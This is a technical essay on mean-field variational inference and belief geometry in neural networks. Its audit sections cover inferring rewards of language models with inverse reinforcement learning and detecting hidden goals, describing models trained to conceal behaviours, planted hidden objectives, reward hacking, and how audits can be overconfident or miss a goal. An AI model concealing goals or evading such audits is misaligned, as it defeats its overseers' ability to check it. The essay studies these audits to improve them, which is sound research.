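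Recurrent networks can learn to retain the information a task requires. In Schwarcz (2026), *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space*, several latent variables jointly determine each observation, and the task is to infer one of them. An observer that updated a separate belief about each variable did worse than one that used exact inference, and the gap grew with the number of observations and interacting variables. In a substantial share of episodes, further evidence lowered the probability that the observer with separate beliefs assigned to the right answer to below chance.

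A fully trained recurrent network matched the exact observer in this task. An echo state network, which leaves its recurrent connections untrained, levelled off at the accuracy of the separate-belief observer. Schwarcz trained both networks directly on the exact beliefs and gave them information about how the variables interacted. The result therefore shows that a recurrent network can learn to match the exact observer, but not whether next-token prediction would lead it to do so.

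### Beyond five separate factors

The evidence for factoring comes from small networks and artificial data. A 120-dimensional space can also easily keep five factors perpendicular, whereas a language model may have to track more factors than its dimensions allow.

Text also contains hidden variables that exclude one another. A document comes from one source, such as an instruction manual or a Reddit thread, and evidence for one source counts against the rest. In *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai trained transformers on sequences that each came from one of two three-state processes. The exact belief consists of a belief about each process's states, scaled by the probability that the process generated the sequence. These two probabilities sum to one. A linear map from the activations recovered the exact belief with an $R^2$ of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for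 an untrained network.

The network had therefore learned the dependence between the alternative sources. Representing it took few dimensions, because the numbers of states add for alternative sources, rather than multiplying as they do for simultaneous factors. Two alternative three-state sources need five dimensions in total, so dropping the dependence would have saved little.

Evidence from larger language models is thin. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tested models on numerical tasks and found that their joint representation of a distribution's mean and spread was not simply the sum of a part for the mean and a part for the spread. This result covers only numbers, but it is a counterexample to the idea that language models always represent separate quantities by adding separate vectors.

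*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B. The method groups SAE features whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, then tests whether their activity behaves like a mixture of a few extreme cases. In a small transformer trained on five known factors, the method found all five without supervision, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.61. In Gemma it produced 13 candidate groups, and for five of them the mixture predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test.

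One of the five appeared to track grammatical person, and only that one also scored high when Levinson used it to steer the model's output. But steering scores for the random groups overlapped with those of most candidates, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The findings also concern one possible belief at a time, so they don't show whether the model keeps different beliefs separate.

### Faithful to the network, wrong about the world

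Suppose a language model reads a document stating that a supplier is solvent and holds a licence. The document may be unreliable, in which case both statements could be false. An analyst finds two perpendicular subspaces in the network, one for each fact, and reads a probability of 0.90 from each. Even if this describes the network accurately and both probabilities are correct, it would be a mistake to conclude that the two facts are independent, because the network may have discarded their connection.

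The difference matters when one belief changes. In the noisy-token example, learning that the supplier has no licence should reduce the probability that it is solvent to 0.5. If the analyst edited the activations of a network with separate beliefs to represent the supplier as unlicensed, the probability of solvency would stay at 0.90. Keeping the beliefs separate would make the edit precise, but it would also make the result inconsistent with the evidence.

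Even correct probabilities for individual facts can fail to distinguish very different situations. *LAMB* (2026), which proposes a way for language-model agents to represent beliefs, points out that a fact can have a probability of 0.5 because every hypothesis gives it a probability near 0.5, or because some hypotheses give it a probability near 1 and others near 0. If two facts each have a probability of 0.5, they could be independent, or exactly one of them could be true. Listing their probabilities separately does not show which is the case.

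If the network lacks the correlation between the supplier's solvency and its licence, adding that correlation to the description would make it a worse model of the network, even though it would describe the supplier better. The description would then predict that the network lowers its estimate of solvency when the licence turns out to be missing, but this network would not do that. Independence assumed by the analyst's own tools, such as an SAE's prior, is a separate problem.

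## Does the same error affect inference about a model's goals?

The same error affects inference about a model's goals when an auditor describes those goals with a factorised posterior over reward weights. The auditor can then conclude that the data have settled a question they contain no information about. At least one published method for auditing language models uses this approximation. Most other audits for hidden goals return a single answer or a list of guesses, so any overconfidence in them has a different source.

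### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the algorithm looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes the behaviour as given and looks for reward functions that would explain it.

This requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The usual assumption is that better actions are more likely:

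$$p(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))},$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. An agent that follows this rule is "Boltzmann-rational".

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, and that rescaling a reward function leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

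$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for any bounded function $\Phi$. The agent receives an advance for reaching a state and pays it back on leaving. Summed over a whole trajectory with discounting, the extra terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. No action can change it, so the best behaviour stays the same.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if two rewards produce the same behaviour in a noisy (Boltzmann-rational) agent, no amount of that behaviour can distinguish them. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), this ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, someone who only wants to reproduce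 the behaviour in the same environment can ignore differences due to potential shaping. But an auditor usually wants to predict behaviour in new situations, where rewards that have produced the same behaviour so far may produce different behaviour.

### What a reward posterior should show

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, updates a prior over reward functions with the likelihood above. The resulting posterior should be narrow where the behaviour is informative and as wide as the prior where the behaviour cannot distinguish between rewards. More data of the same kind should not narrow the posterior in the second case.

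Ramachandran and Amir sampled the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which has to work out the optimal behaviour again for each candidate reward. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) used variational inference instead, because its environments were complicated enough that training a network once took minutes, and a sampler would have needed thousands of such runs in sequence.

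A distribution over rewards doesn't always represent the observer's uncertainty about them. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) also fits a variational distribution to the reward for each state and action, but it assumes that the reward itself varies from one occasion to the next. A wide distribution then means that the reward varies widely, and more data need not narrow it.

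### What the variational versions factorise

Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, trains two networks. An encoder takes a state and returns a mean and a variance for its reward. A second network estimates $Q^*$ and predicts the agent's actions. The objective measures how accurately the second network predicts those actions, subtracts a KL penalty for each visited state, and adds a term with weight $\lambda$ that keeps the two networks consistent. The encoder returns no covariances, so the rewards of different states are independent in the posterior.

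Behaviour usually creates such covariances. If an agent always crosses one room to reach another, its route gives evidence about the combined reward of the two rooms, much as the observer in the two-cause example saw only a sum.

In a small gridworld (a board on which an agent moves from square to square), AVRIL's reward uncertainty was high on squares the demonstrator rarely visited, as it should be. A later test was much less favourable. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared AVRIL and their own method, QVIRL, with long Monte Carlo runs on 100 random gridworlds. They counted how often a nominal 90% interval contained a square's true reward:

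| Method | Intervals containing the true reward |
| --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo | 89% |
| QVIRL | 90% |
| AVRIL | 52% |

This looks like the mean-field error, but Bajgar and colleagues attribute it to AVRIL tying the reward posterior to a single estimate of $Q^*$, and so to a single explanation of the behaviour. In a nine-square example, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 on five squares where the Monte Carlo estimate of it was between 40 and 64. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 made almost every variance collapse, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

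A short calculation, which neither paper gives, shows how the consistency term could do this without any help from factorisation. Suppose the $Q^*$ network implies one reward value for a state and the encoder's mean matches it. If the prior standard deviation is $\tau$, the parts of the objective that depend on the encoder's standard deviation $\sigma$ are

$$(1 - n\lambda)\log\sigma - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau^2},$$

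where $n$ is the number of consistency terms for each KL term. The best variance is $(1-n\lambda)\tau^2$ if $n\lambda$ is below 1, and zero otherwise. The gridworld has five actions. If the objective counts consistency once per action and the KL penalty once per state, the collapse comes at exactly $\lambda = 0.2$, which fits the reported behaviour.

QVIRL keeps a distribution over $Q^*$ and models the covariances between its values. Because it makes both changes at once, we can't tell from its success how much of the damage came from ignoring covariances. The damage mattered in practice. When the methods chose which demonstrations to request next, AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests, while QVIRL nearly matched the Monte Carlo method.

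Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied AVRIL to language models in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*. A state is the text so far and an action is the next token. Their network returns a mean and a standard deviation for the reward after each token, and the KL penalty is a sum over tokens, so the posterior factorises across the positions in a text. With GPT-2 as the base model, the resulting reward model picked the more helpful of two responses 72% of the time, compared with 69% for a standard reward model. Cai and colleagues use only the expected reward when they train a language model. The expected total doesn't depend on correlations between the token rewards, so factorising does no direct harm to this training. They did not test whether the standard deviations were right.

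*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also treats the reward as latent and infers a posterior over it from a few demonstrations, partly to stop a language model from exploiting errors in its reward model. An auditor relies more heavily on the width of the posterior, because the width is part of the audit's finding.

### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, based an audit on that width. They trained a copy of a baseline language model to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. For each prompt, they collected one response from the trained copy, $o^+$, and one from the baseline, $o^-$. The audit tries to recover the training reward from these pairs alone.

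The inferred reward is linear, $R(o) = \theta^\top\phi(o)$. The features $\phi(o)$ are the language model's own internal vectors, averaged over the response and standardised, and the weights $\theta$ are the latent variables. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the trained copy's response has the higher reward:

$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi)}, \qquad \Delta\phi = \phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-),$$

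where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. The prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance. The approximate posterior is also a product of normal distributions, fitted by maximising the ELBO. This is mean-field inference in its plainest form.

Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds and used each round's posterior as the next round's prior. They measured ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance matrix, which for a diagonal matrix is $\sum_i \log\sigma_i^2$. They interpreted a steady fall in this value as evidence that the reward was becoming better identified, and a rise as a sign of conflicting data or a wrong model.

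For Llama-3.2-1B, the inferred reward favoured the trained copy's response in 75% of pairs. It also separated toxic from non-toxic texts with an AUC of 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a random toxic text scores worse than a random non-toxic one, so guessing would give 0.5. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 77% and 0.92. In a second experiment, on helpfulness, the inferred reward favoured the trained copy's response in about 73% of pairs for both models. The log-determinant fell in every round, and the accuracy of the inferred reward generally improved.

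The most practical test retrained the baseline model using the posterior mean as the reward. With the mean from round 2 or later, toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. With the mean from round 1, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is good evidence that the later rounds recovered a usable reward. But the test evaluates the posterior mean, which mean-field inference often gets right, and not the variances.

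The reported calibration of the pairwise predictions is harder to assess. Their Brier score (mean squared error) is 0.053. A prediction on the wrong side of 50% has a squared error of at least 0.25, so being wrong on 25% of pairs should give a score of at least 0.062. The Brier score and the 25% error rate must come from different pairs or from differently adjusted probabilities.

### The log-determinant falls whatever the data are

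Bou and colleagues don't discuss this, but in their model the log-determinant has to fall. For round $t$, the averaged-curvature condition for normal approximations gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{i,t}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{i,t-1}^2} + \alpha^2\sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathbb{E}_q[P(1-P)]\,(\Delta\phi_i)^2,$$

where $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability for the pair. Nothing in the sum can be negative. If someone randomly swapped the two responses in half the pairs, the variances would still shrink in every round. They would probably shrink faster, because contradictory pairs keep $P$ near 0.5, where $P(1-P)$ is largest. A rise would mean that the optimisation had not converged.

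The log-determinant also depends on the number of features. It was $-897$ for the smaller Llama model and $-1285$ for the larger one, and Bou and colleagues take the lower value as a sign that identification improves with scale. The two models' internal vectors have 2,048 and 4,096 entries. If the features use all of these entries, the log-determinants per feature are $-0.44$ and $-0.31$, so with the same prior, the posterior over the larger model's weights contracted less per feature.

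### Two rewards that always move together

Return to the assistant that gives honest answers throughout a test. Let $\theta_1$ be its reward for honesty and $\theta_2$ its reward for approval, each with prior variance 1. Suppose that in every pair the more honest response is also the one a checker would approve of, by the same margin. The pairs are then informative about $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and about nothing else, and the posterior precision matrix is approximately

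$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + k\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $k$ grows with the number of pairs. If $\alpha$ and the margins are 1 and each choice is close, a pair adds about 0.25 to $k$, so $k = 50$ takes about 200 pairs and $k = 500$ about 2,000.

| | No data | $k=50$ | $k=500$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True variance of $\theta_1+\theta_2$ | 2 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
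| True variance of $\theta_1-\theta_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean-field variance of either | 2 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| True log-determinant | 0 | −4.6 | −6.9 |
| Mean-field log-determinant | 0 | −7.9 | −12.4 |

The difference $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ is the reward for an honest answer that the checker would dislike, which is probably what the auditor most wants to know. The data contain no information about this difference, so its true variance stays at 2 no matter how many pairs are added. Mean-field estimates the variance at 0.039, then at 0.004 with more pairs, so the ambiguity seems to vanish even though the data have not reduced it.

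Suppose the data put the sum near 2, so that each weight has a mean of about 1. With $k = 50$, the exact posterior gives an 8% chance that the weight on honesty is negative, while mean-field gives a chance of less than one in a trillion. If the auditor instead treated each goal as simply present or absent, mean-field could settle on one of them, as it did with the two nearly coinciding features.

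Even the exact log-determinant falls in this example, because it combines the uncertainty in all directions and the sum really is better known. A more accurate posterior would therefore not make the log-determinant a good measure of identifiability. More pairs of this kind can't improve identifiability, but pairs in which honesty and approval differ could.

It is unclear how much this error affects the real audit. If the audit's prior variance was 1 and it used all 2,048 features, a log-determinant of $-897$ corresponds to a typical variance of about 0.65 per weight. The true variance can't exceed the prior's, so mean-field would have understated the variance of a typical weight by at most about a third. The error could be larger for particular weights, or for all of them if the prior was wider.

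### One round or five?

Bou and colleagues also compared the five-round procedure with a single round on Llama-3.2-1B:

| | One round | Five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Correct pairs | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| AUC on single texts | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Uncertainty about the reward, single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |

They conclude that sequential updates greatly improve identifiability even where accuracy is similar. Bayes' rule gives a reason to doubt this, because multiplying the prior by the pairs' likelihoods in five batches gives the same product as multiplying by them all at once. If both runs used the same pairs, exact inference would give them the same posterior.

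Mean-field inference isn't guaranteed to satisfy this rule, but its variances nearly do. In the formula above, each pair adds to the inverse variance, and splitting the data affects only the average of $P(1-P)$. With a normal likelihood, splitting the data would make no difference.

The obvious alternative explanation is that the single-round run used only a fifth of the data. The paper doesn't specify which pairs that run used, but when it compares sequential updates with "single-round inference" on reward hacking, the single-round reward is the posterior after round 1, which was based on one fifth of the pairs. A rough calculation also fits this explanation, assuming 2,048 features, a prior variance of 1 and equal information about every weight. A log-determinant of $-196$ then means that the data added 0.10 to each inverse variance. Five times as much data would add 0.50 and give a log-determinant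 of about $-830$, not far from $-897$.

The gap between $-196$ and $-897$ may have another explanation, since five rounds also involve five times as many optimisation steps, and a single round may have stopped before its variances converged. Until someone repeats the comparison with the same pairs and full convergence, the gap is poor evidence that updating in rounds identifies the reward better.

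Updating in rounds can even make a mean-field posterior worse. Suppose the example with $k = 50$, centred on a sum of 2, is followed by a second round of pairs in which only honesty varies. These pairs indicate a weight of 2 on honesty, also with precision 50.

| | Honesty | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior mean | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Mean-field, all data at once | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Mean-field, two rounds | 1.49 | 0.99 |

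The correlation from the first round should have lowered the weight on approval, but the two-round procedure discards that correlation before the second round begins, like the observer in the noisy-token example who kept only the marginals. Both mean-field versions end with the same variances and log-determinant, so the auditor could not detect the mistake from the measure of ambiguity.

### Variance and distance from the training data

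Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's Mahalanobis distance from the training data. This distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary little. They conclude that the variance is a reliable way to identify inputs on which the inferred reward can't be trusted.

With a diagonal posterior, the variance is

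$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\phi_i(o)^2.$$

The features are standardised, so the training data are centred on zero and the variance grows as a text moves away from the centre in any direction. If all the $\sigma_i$ are equal, as they are in the prior, the variance is exactly proportional to the squared distance from the centre, which is also the squared Mahalanobis distance when the features are uncorrelated. An auditor who had not yet seen any pairs could therefore find a very high correlation too.

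A correct posterior would also assign more variance to distant texts, so the result doesn't count against the method, but it also doesn't show whether the posterior is well calibrated. In the honesty example, mean-field gives the same variance to a comparison like those in the data and to one that sets honesty against approval, although the true variances differ by a factor of 101 when $k = 50$. Mean-field overstates the variance of the first comparison, as it tends to do for familiar predictions. Bajgar and colleagues test calibration much more directly by counting how often intervals contain the true reward.

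The spurious-marker test has a similar limitation. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked which signal best identified the affected responses:

| Signal | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Toxicity score of the response | 0.55–0.58 |
| Posterior mean of the reward | 0.63–0.70 |
| Posterior variance of the reward | 0.86–0.88 |

The variance clearly detects something that the other two signals miss, and an auditor could use it to flag unusual inputs. But the comparison leaves out distance from the training data, which requires no reward model. Given the correlation of 0.989, distance alone might have done about as well.

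The markers were also new to the auditor. A shortcut the model had learned would be a harder case. If a keyword had accompanied the better response in every training pair, the keyword and the real reason for the preference would always appear together. Mean-field inference would then underestimate the variance of both weights, and the keyword would look like a well-established part of the model's goals.

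Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward on fixed features is restrictive and that they used a classifier in place of human judgement. Within those limits, their results support using the posterior mean to rank responses like those in the data, but the claims about identifiability need stronger evidence.

### Audits without a reward posterior

Several audits from 2026 look for hidden goals without computing a posterior, so the mean-field error can't arise in them. They have to deal with the same ambiguity, though. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also compare a trained language model with its baseline, but they fit a neural network that returns one reward for each response. Under their model the reward equals

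$$R(x,o) = \log\frac{\pi_E(o\mid x)}{\pi_0(o\mid x)} + \log Z(x),$$

up to scale, where $\pi_E$ and $\pi_0$ are the two models' probabilities for response $o$ to prompt $x$. The last term depends only on the prompt. It cancels whenever the method compares responses to the same prompt, so the data can't determine it.

Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards fit the same behaviour and argue that they need only one that explains the change faithfully. Their reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. They then split the reward into sparse autoencoder features and flag those that make unusually large contributions to known examples of reward hacking. If two features always occur together, the data can't determine how much of the reward to attribute to each, and a single estimate doesn't show this ambiguity.

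*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI agent's ability to investigate 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The agent finishes with ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. Unlike a single estimate, ten guesses can include rival explanations, but they have no probabilities attached, so nobody can check whether the agent was overconfident. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generates varied texts for the model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model to have the behaviour, so the same goal can be easy or hard to find.

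In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two language models. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the part of the activations that features shared with other models could not explain. Suppressing the features they found reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero without affecting the control prompts. An intervention like this can separate two explanations that always coincide in the observed behaviour, provided the auditor can suppress one without the other.

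All of these planted goals come from deliberate, narrow training. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether tools that help find implanted behaviours also help with behaviours that arise naturally.

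## How can the error be detected and corrected?

If a mean-field approximation has the right means, an analyst can recover the missing variances and correlations with fairly little computation. Recovering an explanation that the approximation has left out is harder, because the approximation contains almost no information about it.

### Linear response

Mean-field variational inference often gets the means right even when it gets the variances wrong. *Linear Response Methods for Accurate Covariance Estimates from Mean Field Variational Bayes*, by Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, uses a technique from statistical physics to correct the variances based on the means.

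Adding a small term $t z_1$ to the log posterior nudges $z_1$ upwards. Under the exact posterior, the mean of every latent variable then moves by $t$ times its covariance with $z_1$, so measuring how the means respond to nudges gives the covariances.

Take the two normal variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and let both means be 0. After the nudge, the mean-field updates are

$$m_1 = 0.9\,m_2 + 0.19\,t, \qquad m_2 = 0.9\,m_1.$$

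The solution is $m_1 = t$ and $m_2 = 0.9t$, so the variance of $z_1$ is 1 and its covariance with $z_2$ is 0.9. Both values are exact, although the mean-field variance of $z_1$ is only 0.19.

For any number of variables, the corrected covariance matrix is

$$\hat\Sigma = (I - VH)^{-1}V,$$

where $V$ is the mean-field covariance matrix and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z \mid x)]$ with respect to the means. In the example, $V$ has 0.19 on its diagonal and $H$ has $0.9/0.19$ off its diagonal, so

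$$\hat\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 0.19 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.19 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The formula is exact for every normal posterior, and for other posteriors its accuracy depends on how accurate the mean-field means are. Giordano and colleagues tested it on 198 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 points from two clusters, and its results closely matched those of a Monte Carlo sampler. In a regression with group effects, mean-field often got one parameter's mean wrong. The corrected uncertainty for that parameter was also wrong, though better than the uncorrected one. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, object that an analyst can't test the assumption that the means are accurate.

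The slowest step is solving a linear system with one row per latent variable. In the cluster model, the computing time grew linearly with the number of data points and roughly with the cube of their dimension.

The same formula applies to on/off features. $V$ then has $r_i(1-r_i)$ on its diagonal, and the off-diagonal entries of $H$ are minus the cosines times the noise precision. For the earlier pair of features, with the activation halfway between their directions, it gives these variances:

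| Cosine | Exact | Mean-field | Linear response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.157 | 0.145 | 0.158 |
| 0.2 | 0.215 | 0.182 | 0.388 |
| 0.95 | 0.250 | 0.0007 and 0.00001 | 0.0007 and 0.00001 |

The correction works well at a cosine of 0.1. At 0.2 it gives a variance above 0.25, which is impossible for an on/off variable. Each feature's response to a nudge feeds back through the other feature, and this feedback grows without limit as the cosine approaches 0.26, where the mean-field solution splits in two.

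At 0.95 mean-field has already settled on one feature, and the correction changes its variances by about two parts in a million. A small nudge can't move the approximation from one explanation to the other, so linear response has nothing to measure. (At the unstable, even-handed solution the formula gives a variance of $-0.012$. A negative variance does at least show that the solution is not an optimum.)

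### Keeping some of the correlations

Another option is to fit a richer family of distributions from the start. In *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, Margossian and Saul also study families with a full matrix of scales and correlations, such as all multivariate normal distributions. They prove that minimising reverse KL over such a family recovers every correlation exactly if the posterior's log density is concave and its contours are ellipses of the same shape. The variances can still be wrong by a common factor, because the posterior may have heavier or lighter tails than the approximation.

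The average error in the correlations was 0.014 for a genetics model with 305 latent variables, but 0.27 for an artificial mixture of two normal distributions and 0.26 for a crescent-shaped posterior. The richer family also doesn't recover a dropped explanation. When Margossian and Saul fitted one normal distribution to two equal peaks at $-10$ and $10$, centering it at the midpoint gave a worse fit than centering it anywhere nearby, and the best fit was centered at one of the peaks.

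A full covariance matrix for $m$ variables has $m(m-1)/2$ correlations. Goplerud and colleagues reduce the cost by choosing which dependencies to keep. Their partly factorised family has the form

$$q(\theta) = q(\theta_C \mid \theta_U)\prod_{k \in U} q(\theta_k),$$

where each $\theta_k$ is a whole group of effects, such as all the state effects. The groups in $U$ are independent of one another, but those in $C$ can depend on everything.

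The survey of 1,000 people in 50 states might also cover ten age groups, with two respondents for every combination of state and age. If the age effects, like the state effects, have variance 1, the true posterior variance of the national average is $1/50 + 1/10 + 1/1000 = 0.121$. Full factorisation gives 0.001. Putting only the national average in $C$ gives exactly 0.121, because every state has the same mix of ages and so state and age effects aren't confounded.

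This choice would fail if the second group were counties instead of ages. Raising a state's effect and lowering the effects of all its counties by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, so the state effects would have to be in $C$ too. The computation per iteration can grow with the cube of the number of effects in $C$, so Goplerud and colleagues recommend including only effects that have others nested inside them.

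They also found that, for a normal posterior, slow convergence indicates poor uncertainty estimates, which gives users a warning sign without extra computation. The number of iterations the algorithm needs is inversely proportional to the smallest ratio of approximate to true variance in any direction. At a correlation of 0.9, each cycle of updates removes only 19% of the remaining error in the means, compared with 75% at a correlation of 0.5. Slow convergence is not a useful warning sign for on/off variables, since the algorithm needed only two updates to become nearly certain about one of the two overlapping features.

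### Resampling the data

In *Variational bagging*, Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025) keep the mean-field family and change the data. They draw many datasets from the original with replacement, fit a mean-field approximation to each, and average the fitted distributions. The fitted means vary across datasets, so the average is wider than any single fit. The means of correlated parameters vary together, so the average also reflects their correlation. With plenty of data, the covariance of the average is the mean-field covariance plus the covariance of the estimates.

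For two parameters with correlation 0.9 and true variance 1 (in suitable units), this gives the correct covariance, 0.9, but a variance of $0.19 + 1 = 1.19$, which is too large. Fan and colleagues suggest halving the variances when the model is correct, but this is exact only for uncorrelated parameters, and here it gives 0.595 instead of 1. Subtracting the mean-field variance of 0.19 gives the correct value. Their alternative rule, which adjusts the size of the resampled datasets, has the same effect for any single quantity.

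In a test with two normal means, about 30 resampled datasets were enough to match a Monte Carlo sampler closely, even with only 50 observations. The correlation in that test was 0.5. At that correlation, halving gives 0.875 instead of 1, an error that is easy to miss in a plot.

Bagging has an advantage when the model is wrong, because the spread of the fitted means reflects how much the estimates vary from sample to sample, whether or not the model describes the data. But this spread still measures uncertainty about the best-fitting parameters of the wrong model. Bagging also can't remove a bias that every fit shares, such as the mean-field tendency to estimate directions that are too far apart.

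The method works only for quantities that many observations share, such as a dictionary. It doesn't work for inferring which features are active on a particular token, because each token has only one activation and there is nothing to resample.

### Credible sets: "one of these"

When two features explain an activation equally well, the useful answer is that one of them is on. Geneticists needed the same kind of answer for neighbouring DNA variants, and in 2020 Wang and colleagues introduced a model that gives it, the "sum of single effects". As *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model* explains, it writes the vector of effects as

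$$b = b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_L,$$

where each $b_l$ has exactly one non-zero entry. The analyst sets $L$, the largest number of effects allowed.

For each effect, the algorithm subtracts what the other effects are expected to explain, then computes the exact probability that each variable is responsible for the remainder. It cycles through the effects until the estimates stop changing. The approximation still treats the $L$ effects as independent. But as *Bayesian Multi-task Variable Selection with an Application to Differential DAG Analysis* (2022) points out, it does not treat the variables' on/off indicators as independent, which matters most when the variables are highly correlated.

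The output is a credible set for each effect. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) describes building one by adding variables in decreasing order of probability until the total passes a chosen level, such as 95%. In the example with two nearly coinciding features, a model with one effect gives each feature a probability of 0.5 when the activation is midway between them, so the 95% set contains both. If the activation is exactly $\phi_2$, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, so the set still contains both. Mean-field gives one feature a probability of 0.999 in either case.

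Some sets are too vague to be useful. The original algorithm reports a set only if every pair of variables in it has a correlation above 50%, according to *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* (2022). For features, a minimum cosine similarity could serve the same purpose.

Choosing $L$ can also be awkward. In *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases*, a study of how genes affect blood proteins, the algorithm sometimes reported overlapping sets. The researchers tried every $L$ from 2 to 10 and kept the largest for which no variant in one set was correlated with a variant in another.

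Because the effects are independent, the model cannot represent a choice between one feature and a pair of features. If a third direction is the sum of the first two and the activation lies along it, either the third feature is present alone or the first and second are present together. One effect could be split between the third and the first, and another between nothing and the second, but then the combination of the third and the second would also get substantial probability. A credible set can also contain only features in the dictionary, so if the dictionary has no direction for the feature that is present, the 95% probability is spread over the wrong candidates.

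### Comparing the approximation with the posterior

The ELBO can't show whether an approximation is good enough, because nobody knows the value it would reach if the approximation were exact. Yao and colleagues instead use importance sampling, drawing samples from $q$ and computing the ratio $p(z,x)/q(z)$ for each. If $q$ is too narrow, a few samples from its edges have very large ratios. The statistic $\hat k$ measures how heavy this tail of large ratios is. Yao and colleagues consider the approximation good if $\hat k$ is below 0.5, usable between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7.

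For two normal variables with a positive correlation, $\hat k$ approaches the correlation as the number of samples grows. The example with a correlation of 0.9 is therefore well above the 0.7 threshold and fails. A correlation of 0.69 passes, although each mean-field variance is then 48% too small. Yao and colleagues recommend using the ratios to reweight the samples whenever $\hat k$ is below 0.7, which would correct most of this error.

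$\hat k$ shows whether reweighting will work, but not necessarily whether the approximation is accurate. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019), an approximation with a $\hat k$ of 0.40 was less accurate than one with 0.55. In *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), $\hat k$ was unrelated to the errors in the estimated distances to supernovae.

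This diagnostic works worst when the approximation drops an explanation. In the two-feature example, the ratio of posterior to approximation is about 0.5 for "only the first", "neither" and "both". It is enormous for "only the second", but $q$ produces that setting about once in 180 million draws. In any realistic sample, the ratios would therefore be nearly equal, as if the fit were perfect. The analyst also can't tell that they are near 0.5 rather than 1, because the posterior is known only up to a constant.

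Restarting the algorithm from different points is a better check, and it can also repair the error. Some runs settle on the first feature and others on the second. If each solution fits its own peak well, its posterior weight is proportional to the exponential of its ELBO. When the activation is exactly $\phi_2$, this gives the correct weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The starting points have to differ, but BeFOND, the method of Vafaii and colleagues, always starts from the prior, so running it again on the same token gives the same answer. Ten separate ambiguous pairs on one token would give 1,024 solutions, so agreement between a few restarts doesn't rule out other solutions.

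### Checking against known answers

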